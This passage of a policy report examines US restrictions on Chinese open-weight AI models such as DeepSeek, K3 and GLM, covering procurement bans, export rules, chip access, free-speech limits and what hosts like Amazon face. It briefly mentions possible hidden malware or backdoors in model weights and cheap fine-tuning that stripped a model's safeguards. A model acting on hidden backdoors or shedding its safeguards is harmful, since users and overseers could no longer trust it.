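The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued its order against DeepSeek in July and published it in October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with third-party products developed using DeepSeek. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) notes that the order exempts national security systems, that agencies could ask for exceptions, and that DHS will review it every year. Contractors whose civilian contracts include the relevant clause must look for DeepSeek in their work and their subcontractors' work. They must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

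A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs can't use DeepSeek on Bedrock, but a private hospital still can. If the private hospital treats veterans under a contract with that clause, it has to check whether any of its software uses DeepSeek for that work. These rules apply even though the model runs in an American data centre.

Three of DHS's four reasons don't apply to weights on Amazon's machines. They concern DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data users give when they open accounts, and flaws in its iPhone app. DHS also said that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. That reason would apply to a hosted copy, and it is the hardest of the four to test.

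The chairmen want to extend the ban to every Chinese-developed model, with narrow waivers, and to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could not pay for these models. American hospitals count as critical infrastructure, so the effect on them would depend largely on how "high-risk" is defined. Software that adjusts a drip would presumably qualify, while an assistant that drafts letters might not. If the rule also covered programs written with a Chinese model, Amazon could easily comply by blocking the models in certain accounts, but its customers would have to identify old code written with them.

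#### The Entity List

The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Zhipu, which sells its GLM models abroad as Z.ai, is on the list because, the department says, its AI research advances China's military modernisation, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that listing adds licence requirements for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country when the listed organisation is a party to the transaction. Most of the usual exceptions no longer apply.

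These rules cover what goes to Zhipu. When Amazon downloads GLM 5.3 and serves it from Virginia, it is receiving files rather than sending them, so the listing does not by itself forbid Amazon to offer the model. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets a host run that model without dealing with the company. Amazon would need a licence to ship Nvidia servers to Zhipu, and might need one to share unpublished technical details of its chips with Zhipu while they fixed a performance problem together. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that the way a company interacts with a Chinese model can itself create a violation.

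In April, a Select Committee report called on lawmakers to have Commerce consider listing Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Listing Moonshot would probably not remove K3 from Bedrock. Amazon could keep paying Moonshot a share of its revenue, if it does so now, because money is not an export, but it would have to be careful about any technical help it gave in return.

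Treasury sanctions that froze Moonshot's assets would have a much larger effect. They would generally forbid Americans to pay Moonshot or sign contracts with it, and K3's licence requires a large host to have a contract. That requirement was meant to bring Moonshot income, but it also makes K3 easier for Washington to remove. Sanctions on DeepSeek would disrupt hosts less, because its licence requires no contract or payment.

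#### Remote access to chips

American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many rented them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. TPP is the government's measure of a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an Nvidia B300 at 54,000 TPP, so 223 of them, which fit in 28 eight-GPU servers, exceed the limit. Each server can hold one copy of K3.

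The requirement also covers data centre owners who start renting existing chips to such companies, and American owners have no general exemption. BIS's guidance of 1 December gives operators that already provide these services until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

The rule depends on who rents the computing power, and the model's origin is irrelevant. Amazon would need a licence to rent 300 B300s in Singapore to Alibaba. Serving K3 to an Australian hospital should not count, because the hospital is the one receiving the computing power. However, the rule covers access provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so a contract that pays Moonshot might be worth a lawyer's review. The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States.

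A court could still narrow the rule. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and it supported a bill to change that, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule.

### Could Congress ban the weights?

A ban on private use would go much further than any of these measures and raise a free-speech problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Publishers of K3's weights, or people who want to read and study them, could argue that it protects the weights too.

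The government could reply that people use weights as a machine and don't read 2.8 trillion numbers for their meaning. Courts have not settled the question. A ban on selling access to K3 would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing or downloading its weights, because it would regulate a commercial service. The government also has much more freedom over what its own agencies buy.

The Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, but its decision relied on TikTok's collection of Americans' personal data. Amazon's copy of K3 sends Moonshot no such data, as far as anyone knows, so the government would need evidence of another harm. Booz Allen's percentages would be weak evidence because they lack margins of error and separate results for private copies. Sanctions face another obstacle because the emergency powers law behind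 many of them bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials".

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A cloud company is a chokepoint for ordinary customers, who need its machines to run a model as large as K3, but much less of one for a foreign intelligence service or a well-equipped criminal group.

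### Restrict the models or compete with them?

Bresnick and two Georgetown colleagues see a contradiction in American policy. Washington encourages exports of American chips, which companies then use to serve Chinese models around the world. At least 16 hosts headquartered outside China, including Bedrock, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Serving these models earns money for some Chinese developers and increases China's influence.

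The argument is persuasive about market share, but it doesn't show that American customers would be safer if American hosts stopped offering the models. Some would pay more for a closed model. Others would send their prompts to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own service, which stores them in China. Russia or Saudi Arabia could still run the downloaded weights. Hosting the models in the United States helps them spread, but it also puts the prompts under American law.

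Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies would "as always" put lower costs ahead of security. DoorDash's precautions suggest that some large firms do better, but the committees looked at only three companies, all of which knew that Congress was watching.

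Politicians who disagree about bans often agree about building an American alternative. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the Select Committee, wants the United States to lead in open models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the chairmen propose a national initiative that would provide public computing power, shared testing facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This access would permit American open-weight developers to train on frontier models' answers, which the advisory accuses Chinese firms of doing without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to accept, or be paid for, competitors trained this way.

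An American open-weight model would remove the worry about Chinese censorship and make a foreign backdoor less likely. It would not solve the cyber problem, because anyone could download it, and a few thousand dollars of further training might strip its safeguards, as it did Zhipu's. Companies may move away from Chinese models anyway. Cursor's owner, Anysphere, told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk". Anysphere now belongs to SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and so has its own replacement to promote.

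The chairmen will not lead the next step, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tighter chip controls have support in both parties, so they have better prospects than a general ban on Chinese models.

### If the releases stop

The chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. Xi Jinping has publicly encouraged open source without conditions, but China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

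American policy may slow the releases first. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late and might not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects efforts against distillation to affect smaller updates sooner, because those depend more on fine-tuning. He expects limits on remote computing to affect the large training runs behind new flagships.

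After a halt, a hospital with a copy of K3 could keep using it, and the maintainers of vLLM and other serving software could still fix bugs in those programs. Over time the model would fall behind. Others could fine-tune K3 on new medical guidance or against new jailbreaks, but they could not rebuild it from scratch because nobody outside Moonshot has its training data.

Customers on Bedrock are more exposed, because Amazon's right to host K3 depends on an agreement with Moonshot. If Beijing forbade Moonshot to renew the agreement, Amazon might have to withdraw the model even though the weights remained public. A hospital could then look for a host small enough to fall below the licence's revenue threshold, or run K3 for its own staff, which the licence allows without a separate agreement.

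Closed American models can become unavailable faster. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable became available again on 1 July. Until then, a hospital that relied on Fable had to use another model, but one that ran an open-weight model on its own server could have kept using it.
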